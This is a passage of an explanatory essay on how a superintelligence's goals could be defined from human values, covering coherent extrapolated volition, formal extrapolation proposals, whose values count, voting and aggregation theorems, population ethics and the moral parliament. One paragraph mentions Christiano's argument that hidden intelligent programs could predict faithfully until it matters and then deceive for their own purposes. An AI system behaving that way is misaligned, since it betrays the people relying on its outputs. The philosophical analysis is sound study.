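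The claim about infinitely many conditions is the weakest. People routinely work out what a friend would want in situations nobody has listed, and a machine could learn to do the same. People turn to an indirect procedure because it is hard to say which values are better. The missing connection is a more serious problem. It resembles Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since someone who knew every fact could still be cruel. Defenders of CEV can reply that it starts with people's existing values, including their wish to be better, and so does not derive values from facts. That reply works only for people who have such a wish and whose idea of being better is good.

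### Attempts at an exact definition

A few researchers have tried to turn extrapolation into mathematics. In 2012, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that a machine could in principle maximise. It has three steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about a person's behaviour or brain, and define a model of the person as the simplest kind of program that predicts the data.
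2. Imagine this model in a simple virtual world with an unlimited computer, where the simulated person can think for as long as necessary, run experiments and work with copies of herself.
3. Take whatever utility function she finally writes down as the machine's goal.

Running this simulation would be impossible, but the machine could instead reason about its probable result, much as a person can be confident, without finishing a long calculation, that the answer will be even. On the first day it might conclude that the simulated person would almost certainly not want the machine to kill everyone.

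Christiano's definition does not say how the simulated person should reflect, so she has to decide for herself whether to read the dangerous novel and how to keep her copies sane. The first step may also go wrong, because the simplest program that predicts the data might not be a model of a person. Christiano later argued that some very simple programs might contain intelligent beings who would predict the data correctly until the predictions mattered, and then change them for their own purposes.

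June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which she wrote as computer code, tries to define more of the reflection. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain. For each brain, the program looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, explains its behaviour compactly and represents the person as reasonably rational. This procedure includes both the person's ordinary desires and the standards by which she decides what to value. The program then works out what those standards imply and combines the results for different people.

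Ku's proposal responds directly to the theorem that behaviour cannot reveal a person's goals, because it uses the brain's structure and an explicit assumption of rationality to choose between explanations. But choosing the exact form of that assumption means deciding what counts as a mistake, and someone with a different view of rationality could attribute different values to the same brain. People's standards may also contradict one another or leave a question unsettled. Nobody can run the program, so nobody has checked whether it would find values that a real person would recognise as her own.

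Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) models a mind as part of the world rather than separately. A researcher creates a large, unique computer file that stands for a question, then spends a fixed period, perhaps a day, writing an answer in another file. The formula locates both files within a mathematical description of the universe and determines what the second would have contained if the first had contained a different question. Each answer can serve as the next question, so the formula can link many of these imaginary days. A chain of 36,500 would give the researcher a century to define a utility function, although she would start each day knowing only what the file contained about the earlier work.

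Leake's formula needs an exact way to find the files in a complete description of physics and to replace one of them without disturbing anything else. It also has to exclude false matches, such as a copy of the file in a world that someone designed to give misleading answers. Even if all of that worked, the result would depend on what one researcher, or a small group, did with the imaginary time. Like Christiano, Leake makes the definition exact by leaving the reflection to the people inside it, so the machine will adopt whatever goal they write down, even if they reason badly or lose their sanity.

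## Whose values should count

Any procedure that extrapolates wishes needs an extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the machine extrapolates and counts. Gabriel asks whether only people alive today should count, or also people not yet born, nonhuman animals and other sentient life. Designers cannot leave this question to the procedure, because the procedure needs a base before it can answer anything. If they ask all living humans who should count, for example, they have already excluded everyone else from the decision.

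| Extrapolation base | Who has no vote | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The builders | Almost all of humankind | Other people have a reason to stop the project or finish a rival one first |
| All living humans | The dead, future people, animals, digital minds | The rest matter only as far as living humans would care about them |
| All humans who have ever lived | Future people, animals, digital minds | The dead outnumber the living and could outvote them |
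| Living and future people | The dead, animals, digital minds | The machine's own actions affect who the future voters are |
| All living mammals | The dead, future people, other animals, digital minds | Humans could lose to animals with very strange extrapolated wishes |
| All present and future sentient beings | The dead, and anything that cannot feel | Someone must decide which animals and programs can feel, and anyone able to create minds can create votes |

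### The case for all living humans

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposes starting from the values of all living humans. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the machine starts out.

He illustrated this with an imaginary team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one and was equally afraid of mistakes. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best way to persuade him is to offer advice that he would also want them to follow. If they told him to count only Muslims' values, he might count only Americans' values instead, so they advise him to count everyone's.

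The argument works for people who want rules that their opponents could also accept. It does not give a group that expects to win and does not care what its opponents think any reason to share control. Yudkowsky set such groups aside and admitted he did not know whether the remaining projects would find something to fight over.

Arbital compares the proposal to a dispute between two physicists about the mass of the electron. Neither would want a machine programmed with the other's figure or with a figure in between, but both could accept a machine that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree on a procedure, especially before they know its result. Alice cannot easily persuade Carol that the machine should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own. Counting everyone is therefore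 a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on because it stands out.

### Whether the people included would protect everyone else

A second argument for the same base is that it could still protect those outside it. If animals matter as much as people do, people who knew more and thought longer would presumably realise this. Their extrapolated wishes would protect animals, and might even give them votes. If animals matter less, giving them votes at the start would make a mistake permanent. In 2004, Yudkowsky was content to let the extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. Arbital adds that a committed minority might be enough to protect animals if the machine weighs how strongly people feel, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them in other ways.

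Arbital acknowledges that the builders could use the same argument to count only themselves. If the rest of humankind ought to count, the builders' extrapolated wishes would include them, and if not, including them would be a mistake. Arbital avoids this conclusion by relying on a political difference, which is that other living people can support the project, obstruct it or resent their exclusion, while mammals, distant aliens and the dead cannot. The physicist Leo Szilard's wishes would probably not seem alien to us, but he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if we exclude him, and living people can still choose to count him.

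Infants and tribes that have never heard of AI cannot support or obstruct anything either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and because these people will live in the future the machine creates. Both reasons apply equally to a calf. Arbital's other reasons are that relatives might take offence and that "all living humans" is a simple boundary. These do separate infants from calves, but they concern how adults would react and what adults could easily agree on, not what anyone owes an infant.

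A vote may also do little for an infant. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, since that plan comes only from its genes and parents. A machine that extrapolated the infant's mind alone might turn it into a "super-infant", with greater abilities but no human character. He wanted other people's wishes to influence how infants develop, but accepted that a later civilisation might disagree. Even if infants were included in the base, they would therefore depend on adults' concern for them.

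### Moret's case for counting every sentient being

The argument that humans will protect everyone else fails if most people would not come to care about them, however long they reflected. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, imagines a machine that extrapolates only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Excluding women would do no harm if men, after ideal reflection, wanted to give women's interests equal weight. But they might not, which is a strong reason to include women from the start.

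Moret thinks animals would face a greater risk. People tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and they already cause farm animals immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. If men had treated women that way, we would be less confident in what men would want after reflection. The stakes could also be much larger, because people might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds, and the machine might create sub-programs that can suffer. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable because they are easy to copy and their suffering may be hard to recognise.

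Present behaviour is imperfect evidence about extrapolated wishes, since people who buy meat may not know or think much about how the animals lived. Arbital's stronger reply is that if extrapolated humans would not choose to count animals, then counting them was not right. This follows only if "right" means what people would want on reflection. That definition makes the argument valid, but it leaves animals unprotected if people would not choose to count them.

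Moret proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which would count the extrapolated wishes of all present and future sentient beings. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because even a squirrel wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. His proposal may still exclude beings that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2021) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

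Counting the values of future beings could let the machine choose whose values it has to satisfy. Suppose it maximises the satisfaction of everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create a trillion digital minds that want only to see the number 7, and in a world of eight billion people these would have more than 99% of the votes. Moret would instead have the machine count, at each moment, only the beings that exist then. They would decide which new minds to create, knowing that those minds would also get votes. This prevents the machine from creating voters just because they are easy to satisfy, but a majority might still create minds that agree with it. Victims of a cruel project would also have no vote until they existed. Moret accepts that such projects might start, but expects them to end because the victims' wish to escape suffering would be overwhelming.

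Humans could also be heavily outvoted. If there were a thousand sentient animals for every human and each had an equal vote, humans would have about 0.1% of the votes. To the worry that predators would vote for violence, Moret replies that their prey would vote against it. That is plausible, but it would not persuade many people to accept a future in which they had almost no say. He concedes that promoting his proposal could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. A machine that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might also create vast numbers of miserable ones. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to carry out the proposal.

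### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind once their values were extrapolated. The other 80% could, without disadvantaging themselves, vote to let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They might also vote to remove the 20% from the group whose values are extrapolated. He considered this a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the machine, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

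Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its version, 90% of people would want to own artificial people as slaves, and would value this so much that even strong opposition from the rest could not outweigh it. The usual reasons for sharing control then lose their force. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to the slaves, and the minority building the machine would have no reason to think the majority's verdict wiser than their own. Arbital suggests a procedure with three stages:

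1. The machine extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, ignoring any worry they have about the coming check. It then extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and these accept or reject the first result as a whole. The machine disregards any hope of getting something better by refusing, so that the vote tests only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If the contributors accept, the machine acts on the result.
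2. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes or welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result in the same way.
3. If they reject that too, the machine shuts down safely and the designers think again.

Arbital defends the filter as poetic justice. Someone who thinks it acceptable to override others when he has the power cannot consistently complain when others exclude the part of him that thinks so. This is a good answer to a would-be tyrant, but it is less clear what should happen to someone who would force his religion on others out of sincere concern for their souls, since he cares about their welfare but not their wishes. The contributors also keep their veto without having to pass through the filter.

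The veto is much weaker than control. The two votes can lead to at most three results, so the contributors have no more influence than the three attempts Yudkowsky would allow would give them. But a single vote could decide whether most of humankind loses part of its say, so the contributors no longer have the same vote as everyone else. They can claim only that they will not impose their favourite future, and that nobody can oblige them to build something they find monstrous. People outside the project may accept that claim, but they would also have a reason to become contributors, and the richest could buy the most weight.

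### Equal votes and the danger of a race

A reader who commented on the Arbital page disputes that one vote per living person is an obvious compromise. In the reader's example, Alice wants equal weight for each living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose values the machine can plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on present influence. Dennis would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. Each can argue for their rule, but none of the rules stands out enough to settle the disagreement.

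The reader adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal votes would give the people best placed to cause trouble such an incentive, because a thousand researchers and investors would together have about one eight-millionth of the total weight. The usual answer is that a superintelligence would create enough wealth for everyone to be better off anyway. The reader accepts this for people who mainly want happy, normal lives, but not for those who care about what happens in the world as a whole, because their aims compete for the same resources.

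This objection shows that equal votes need a moral defence as well as a practical one. Weighting votes by power also has a practical drawback, because it rewards people for acquiring power before the machine starts. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises world leaders to avoid any proposal that would encourage others to race. Others have a reason to hurry if they believe that whoever builds a superintelligence first will decide what to do with it. The page doesn't call counting all living humans ideal, but recommends it as a default that many parties could agree on. It treats the question of whose values to count as a distraction for now, since nobody can yet give a superintelligence any chosen goal.

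### How far people's values differ

The choice of which people's values to use matters less if people's extrapolated wishes are similar. Nobody can measure those wishes, but surveys can show what people ask for now. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences on how an AI language model should always behave. One researcher classified the answers using an adapted list of values, marking each value as wanted, opposed or mixed, and a second independently classified a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

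Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%). People meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing.

These percentages exaggerate disagreement, because people wrote down whatever came to mind first. Nobody asked for forgiveness or meaning in life, but that hardly shows that nobody values them. Values that some people requested and others rejected are the clearest evidence of conflict. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% opposed it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask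 for friendliness and care, though the researchers treat comparisons between groups as exploratory.

The survey is about how a chatbot should behave rather than the future of civilisation, and its sample has few people from the Global South. It also records what people say they want, which may differ from what they choose. When the researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models, they found two in which the user had preferred the answer with the most factual errors. Better information might change choices like these. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the dispute over guardrails is ultimately moral, because the two sides disagree about how much risk of harm is acceptable in exchange for unfiltered answers.

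## How conflicting values could be combined

After designers decide whose wishes count, they still need an aggregation rule, a method for turning many people's rankings or utilities into one collective ranking. The most familiar rule is to decide between each pair of options by majority vote, but the results can be inconsistent, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kofi must choose between three futures. In the frontier future, humanity settles the galaxy. In the garden future, it stays on a restored Earth. In the virtual future, people move into simulated worlds.

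| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Frontier | Garden | Virtual |
| Jonas | Garden | Virtual | Frontier |
| Kofi | Virtual | Frontier | Garden |

Ines and Kofi prefer the frontier to the garden, Ines and Jonas prefer the garden to the virtual future, and Jonas and Kofi prefer the virtual future to the frontier. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each person's preferences are consistent, so a machine could maximise any one person's, but no utility function represents the majority's. Whichever future the machine built, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

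### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that other voting rules have similar problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states his result with five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What designers could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Assume that people's rankings follow a helpful pattern |
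| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options, with no cycles | Leave some options unranked |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Impose a ranking that overrides everyone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Give points for each place in a person's ranking |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail | Follow one person |

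No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and two or more people. A rule that follows one person or overrides everyone would fail the test of acceptability, so designers would probably look for a condition to relax among the other three.

Unrestricted domain is hard to give up, because designers would have to choose the rule before anyone knew what people's extrapolated wishes were. They could drop it if those wishes turned out to follow a pattern. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. This might hold if, for example, people disagreed only about how much of the galaxy to settle. The middle of three such options is never anyone's last choice. Each of the three futures above is somebody's last choice, however,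 and Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement on a line fits such a cycle. Real futures differ in so many ways that they probably wouldn't fit on a single line.

Giving up independence allows a points system such as the Borda count. Suppose a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Three people rank the frontier first, the garden second and the virtual future last. Two others rank the garden first, the virtual future second and the frontier last. The garden wins with 7 points to the frontier's 6. Now suppose those two people move the virtual future to last place, below the frontier. The frontier wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed which of the frontier and the garden they prefer. The kind of civilisation chosen could therefore depend on how people rank a losing option, and on who drew up the list of options.

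Arrow's theorem also limits the rule to information about rankings. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so his framework leaves out the fact that Kofi would be miserable in the garden while Ines and Jonas would hardly notice. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include the strength of people's preferences. A superintelligence might know a great deal about that, so this is the most promising way around the theorem, provided that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared.

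### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding up utilities follows from fairly modest assumptions. Suppose each person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the group's preferences meet them too, and the group respects unanimity, including unanimous indifference. Then the group's utility for an outcome o is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from the choice of zero:

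W(o) = w₁ × U₁(o) + w₂ × U₂(o) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(o)

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too, so the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. An equal mix of two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, and it must do the same for the group. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities meets this requirement for every mixture.

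The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ines assigns a utility of 1 to the frontier and 0 to the garden, and Jonas does the reverse. With equal weights, the two futures tie. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so Jonas's choices are equally consistent with a utility of 10 for the garden. On that scale, the garden wins by 10 to 1. Neither person's choices between gambles can determine which scale to use.

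Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights on people's utilities have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about people is available. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that his theorem allows unequal weights, and that equal weights need a further assumption. That assumption means little until the utilities are on a common scale.

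One way to put everyone's utility function on a common scale is to stretch or shrink each one until all have the same variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes how one unusual person could exploit this. Bob wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. If there are 10^24 possible outcomes, Bob's utilities hardly vary, so the machine has to stretch them until his favourite is worth about 10^12 more than any other. For someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the rest, the gap is only 2. Eight billion such people would have a combined weight of at most 1.6 × 10^10 against Bob, so he would outweigh them by about sixty to one. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would stop Bob, but it would also give a person who cared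 mildly about everything as much influence as one who cared desperately.

Brain scans might show how strongly people feel, which could provide a basis for a common scale, but someone would still have to decide which feelings count as welfare and whether a person who feels everything intensely deserves more influence. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an argument that aggregating preferences merely relocates such moral choices, and choosing a common scale is a good example of this.

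Another objection, from Sen, is that utilities measured with gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as their welfare, so a sum of them need not be a sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) respond by starting with an independent ranking that adds up welfare in outcomes without risk. They show that an observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions will judge outcomes by a weighted version of that sum, provided the ranking also extends to gambles under the same conditions. This strengthens the link with welfare but does not determine the weights.

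Many people also want the total to take account of equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* advises designers not to add a term for it to a friendly machine's utility function, arguing that intuitions about sharing out goods are a poor guide to sharing out utility. That is reasonable for money, since an extra thousand dollars usually adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich one's, and the sum already reflects this. The argument works less well when fairness involves chance. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, the sum rates tossing a coin no higher than giving the dose to the first patient, although many people would find the coin fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967 and concluded that a group need not satisfy the independence condition even if individuals should.

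### Learning one reward from many people

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgments when they fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons between pairs of answers. They usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people tend to choose the answer with the higher reward but sometimes make random errors. This method treats disagreement as noise around one correct set of rewards, but people may disagree because they value different things.

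*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank one answer above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the majority's verdicts on every pair of answers, if those verdicts form a ranking that the reward model can express. The paper proves that when rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features, this method and a broad family of similar ones can violate both standards, even if every person has ranked every answer.

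Three answers from their proof illustrate the problem. We can call the two features humour and politeness. Suppose 60% of people give each feature a weight of 1, while the other 40% give politeness a weight of 1 and humour, which they dislike, a weight of −2.

| Answer | Humour | Politeness | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
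| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward that best fits everyone's comparisons gives humour a weight of about 0.27 and politeness a weight of 0, although everyone values politeness. It would therefore score a rude answer with a trace of humour above a polite, humourless one, even if everyone preferred the polite one. The theorem shows that such reversals can also occur in pairs people have already compared.

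The trouble comes partly from using one set of weights for every answer. Ge and colleagues cite a result that, without this restriction, the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, which satisfies unanimity but not majority consistency. They proved that a rule producing a single set of weights cannot guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority preference between each pair of answers.

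Their own rule meets both standards. It gives each answer a point for every other answer it beats in a majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining answer that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. A computer can apply the rule efficiently, but the paper is theoretical and does not test whether the resulting chatbot would be better.

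*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that breaks the two standards less often than the usual method and works with incomplete rankings and majority cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same question in a setting where options have distances from one another.

Majority consistency, which requires choosing any option that beats every other in a majority vote, is a reasonable standard for chatbot answers but a dangerous one for a superintelligence. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines a united 51% of humankind who would find it mildly pleasant if the superintelligence hurt the other 49% as much as possible. A majority-consistent rule would choose this outcome. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war over it, but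 a superintelligence could remove that risk.

### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people, but a superintelligence could affect how many people ever exist. Parfit showed in 1984 how hard it is to compare populations of different sizes.

| World | People | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 billion, and 1 billion others | 100 for the first group, 50 for the others |
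| B | 2 billion | 80 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. Yet many people think B is worse than A. These three judgments are inconsistent, like the majority's verdicts on the three futures. Anyone who resolves the conflict by preferring B can be taken through the same steps repeatedly, with the population doubling and welfare falling by a fifth each time. After twenty rounds, there are about a million times as many people, each with a welfare of about 1.15. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a world is better than A.

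A machine that maximised average welfare would avoid that problem but have another. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person who suffers, at −10, would lower the average to 98.9. Adding 100 people with decent lives, at 10 each, would lower it to 55, so the machine would choose to add the person who suffers instead.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy all of these conditions:

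- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- For some number of people, adding that many with excellent lives and one with a life slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding the same total number with lives barely worth living.
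- The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
- It never prefers adding people with bad lives to adding people with good ones.
- It never ranks a perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley used such results to argue that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have exact objective functions. He proposed giving them uncertain objectives instead, either as a partial ranking that leaves some outcomes unranked or as probabilities assigned to several complete rankings.

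The impossibility results then set a minimum on the machine's uncertainty. Every complete ranking of A, A+ and B breaks at least one of the three judgments, so the probabilities of breaking each judgment must add up to at least 1. The machine must therefore assign at least one judgment a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong. For a cycle of n judgments, the minimum is 1/n.

Such a machine would treat hard cases as hard and could hand them to people. But if it has to act alone, it needs a way to choose despite its uncertainty. A partial ranking would not tell it which of two unranked worlds to create. If it assigned probabilities to its possible objectives, it could maximise their weighted average, but that average is itself an exact objective function. Averaging would also require a common scale for the objectives. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of someone unsure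 whether total or average happiness matters, who considers an act that raises the total by 5 and lowers the average by 2. Neither theory shows how to weigh the 5 against the 2.

### The parliamentary model

Bostrom suggested combining conflicting moral theories through an imaginary parliament, an idea he had developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability of being correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and those whose theory gives little weight to one issue can trade their votes on it for support on another. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this. They act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain.

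Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and values option X at 10 and option Y at 0, while another has 40 delegates and the opposite values. Under majority voting, X wins. If the delegates instead expect a lottery weighted by votes, the first theory expects 6 and the second 4, so both would rather vote for a compromise worth 7 to each. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) count this incentive to compromise among the model's main advantages. They admit that voting on each question separately can still produce Condorcet's cycles. A single vote on everything would avoid this but would be too complicated for a person, though perhaps not for a superintelligence.

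Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour developing and testing a parliamentary approach to alignment. Arbital had already adapted the parliamentary model to CEV, with people in place of moral theories. Cederborg objected in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that people, unlike most moral theories, may want to hurt one another. He imagined a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The model's lottery gives their votes some chance of bringing about that punishment, so the other delegates will make concessions to stop them from casting those votes.

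Suppose 1% of people want an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would vote for one worth +1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If there is no deal, each member of the majority expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The majority would then do better to accept any outcome worth more than −0.01. The fanatics could demand every resource in the universe in exchange for leaving the others with an outcome no worse than 0. If the fanatics' favourite outcome were worth −1,000 to the majority, the majority would expect −9.01 and might agree to a lesser punishment worth −9. A group therefore gains more power the more harm it wants to do. A superintelligence could also inflict suffering far beyond anything in history, so a much smaller group might be able to make such demands.

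Refusing to give in to blackmail would not help, because the fanatics are not bluffing. Extrapolation might remove their hatred if it rests on false beliefs, but this would have to work for nearly all of them, because the model gives so much power to even a few remaining fanatics.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator, a lottery that decides who gets their way. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

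Removing the lottery would bring back the problem of the united 51%. Cederborg instead proposes giving each person a say over wishes that concern them. The machine would count a wish about Steve only if the wish expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This would block the fanatics' demand to torture him. But a fanatic who wanted to punish Steve for the good of his soul might claim to be concerned for his well-being, so designers would need a definition of well-being that excluded such punishment. They would also have to decide which wishes are about Steve. For example, if Steve wants to attack his neighbour, the neighbour's wish to stop him concerns them both.

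### Acting only where people agree

Defenders of CEV can reply that the machine does not need to settle every conflict, because it should act only where extrapolated wishes cohere. Arbital compares this to fetching juice for two friends. If there is a kind they both like, you bring that. If not, you look for one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide whose favourite to bring.

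The reply is strong for emergencies, but it depends on what counts as agreement. Unanimity would be safest, and unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle. But among billions of people, someone will probably object to any action, and someone else to inaction. Cederborg makes this point in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* against a proposal to let the parliament consider only options that make nobody worse off, because he thinks no such options would exist.

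A lower threshold, such as 90%, would let the machine act, but 90% agreement on each comparison doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose ten people are choosing between ten futures, numbered 1 to 10. The first person ranks them in order, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten people prefer future 1 to future 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to 9 and 10. But nine also prefer future 10 to future 1. With a hundred people and a hundred futures, the same kind of cycle can occur with 99% agreement.

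The machine could avoid such circles if it compared each option only with doing nothing, and acted when enough people preferred the option. But several options may pass this test. Nearly everyone might prefer almost any peaceful division of the galaxy to leaving it empty, even if each person wanted a different one. The machine would then need weights, a lottery or some other fair procedure to choose between them.

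## Moral truth as the standard

Any way of combining people's wishes requires decisions about whose wishes count and how much. If some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, designers might avoid making those decisions themselves by telling a superintelligence to do what is morally right and letting it work out what that is.

### From better moral thinking to moral rightness

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", meaning that moral questions have correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence. He wanted the machine's top goal to be friendliness, and did not yet propose moral truth for that role. He suggested asking the machine to estimate how people would judge an outcome after very long and careful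 thought.

In the chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing* of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered giving a machine the goal of doing what is morally right, a proposal he called "moral rightness". He observed that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a designer who was certain that only pleasure matters would have to decide how to weigh its intensity against its duration, and whether two identical brain states contain twice as much pleasure as one. With an 80% chance of answering each of ten such questions correctly, the designer would get them all right only about 11% of the time, and a superintelligence would probably do better.

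The proposal has several advantages over CEV. Designers would not have to choose an extrapolation base or decide how much agreement the machine needs before it acts. The machine would do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated wishes were vile. A commenter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), an online reading-group discussion of the book, favoured moral rightness if there was evidence that "our true values suck".

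Philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, but Bostrom pointed out that the terms in the definition of CEV are difficult too. He suggested that a machine with an ordinary adult's command of language could learn what people mean by "right" and then refine its understanding. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement. Current language models use the word "right" competently, but this does not determine which goal the machine would have, because philosophers also use the word competently and disagree about what it refers to.

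### Whether "do what is right" picks out a goal

Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main theories have different implications for a machine told to do what is right.

| View | Status of "slavery is wrong" | What "do what is right" picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | True whatever anyone thinks | A goal that people may not know or like |
| Relativism | True by some standards, perhaps false by others | Nothing until someone chooses a standard |
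| Constructivism | True if a suitable process of reflection, starting from people's attitudes, would support it | A goal that depends on the process and on whose attitudes it starts from |
| Error theory | False, because there are no moral facts | Nothing, because no action is right |
| Non-cognitivism | An expression of disapproval, not a description of a fact | Nothing to discover, so someone must supply the attitudes |

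Moral realism suits the proposal best, but the machine would still need evidence about moral facts, which cameras and experiments may not provide. Philosophers often reject a theory because its implications are repugnant. One commenter in Grace's discussion worried that a machine without our evolutionary history would lack the gut reactions it needed to begin. A machine trained on human writing could learn those reactions, but it might also learn human moral mistakes.

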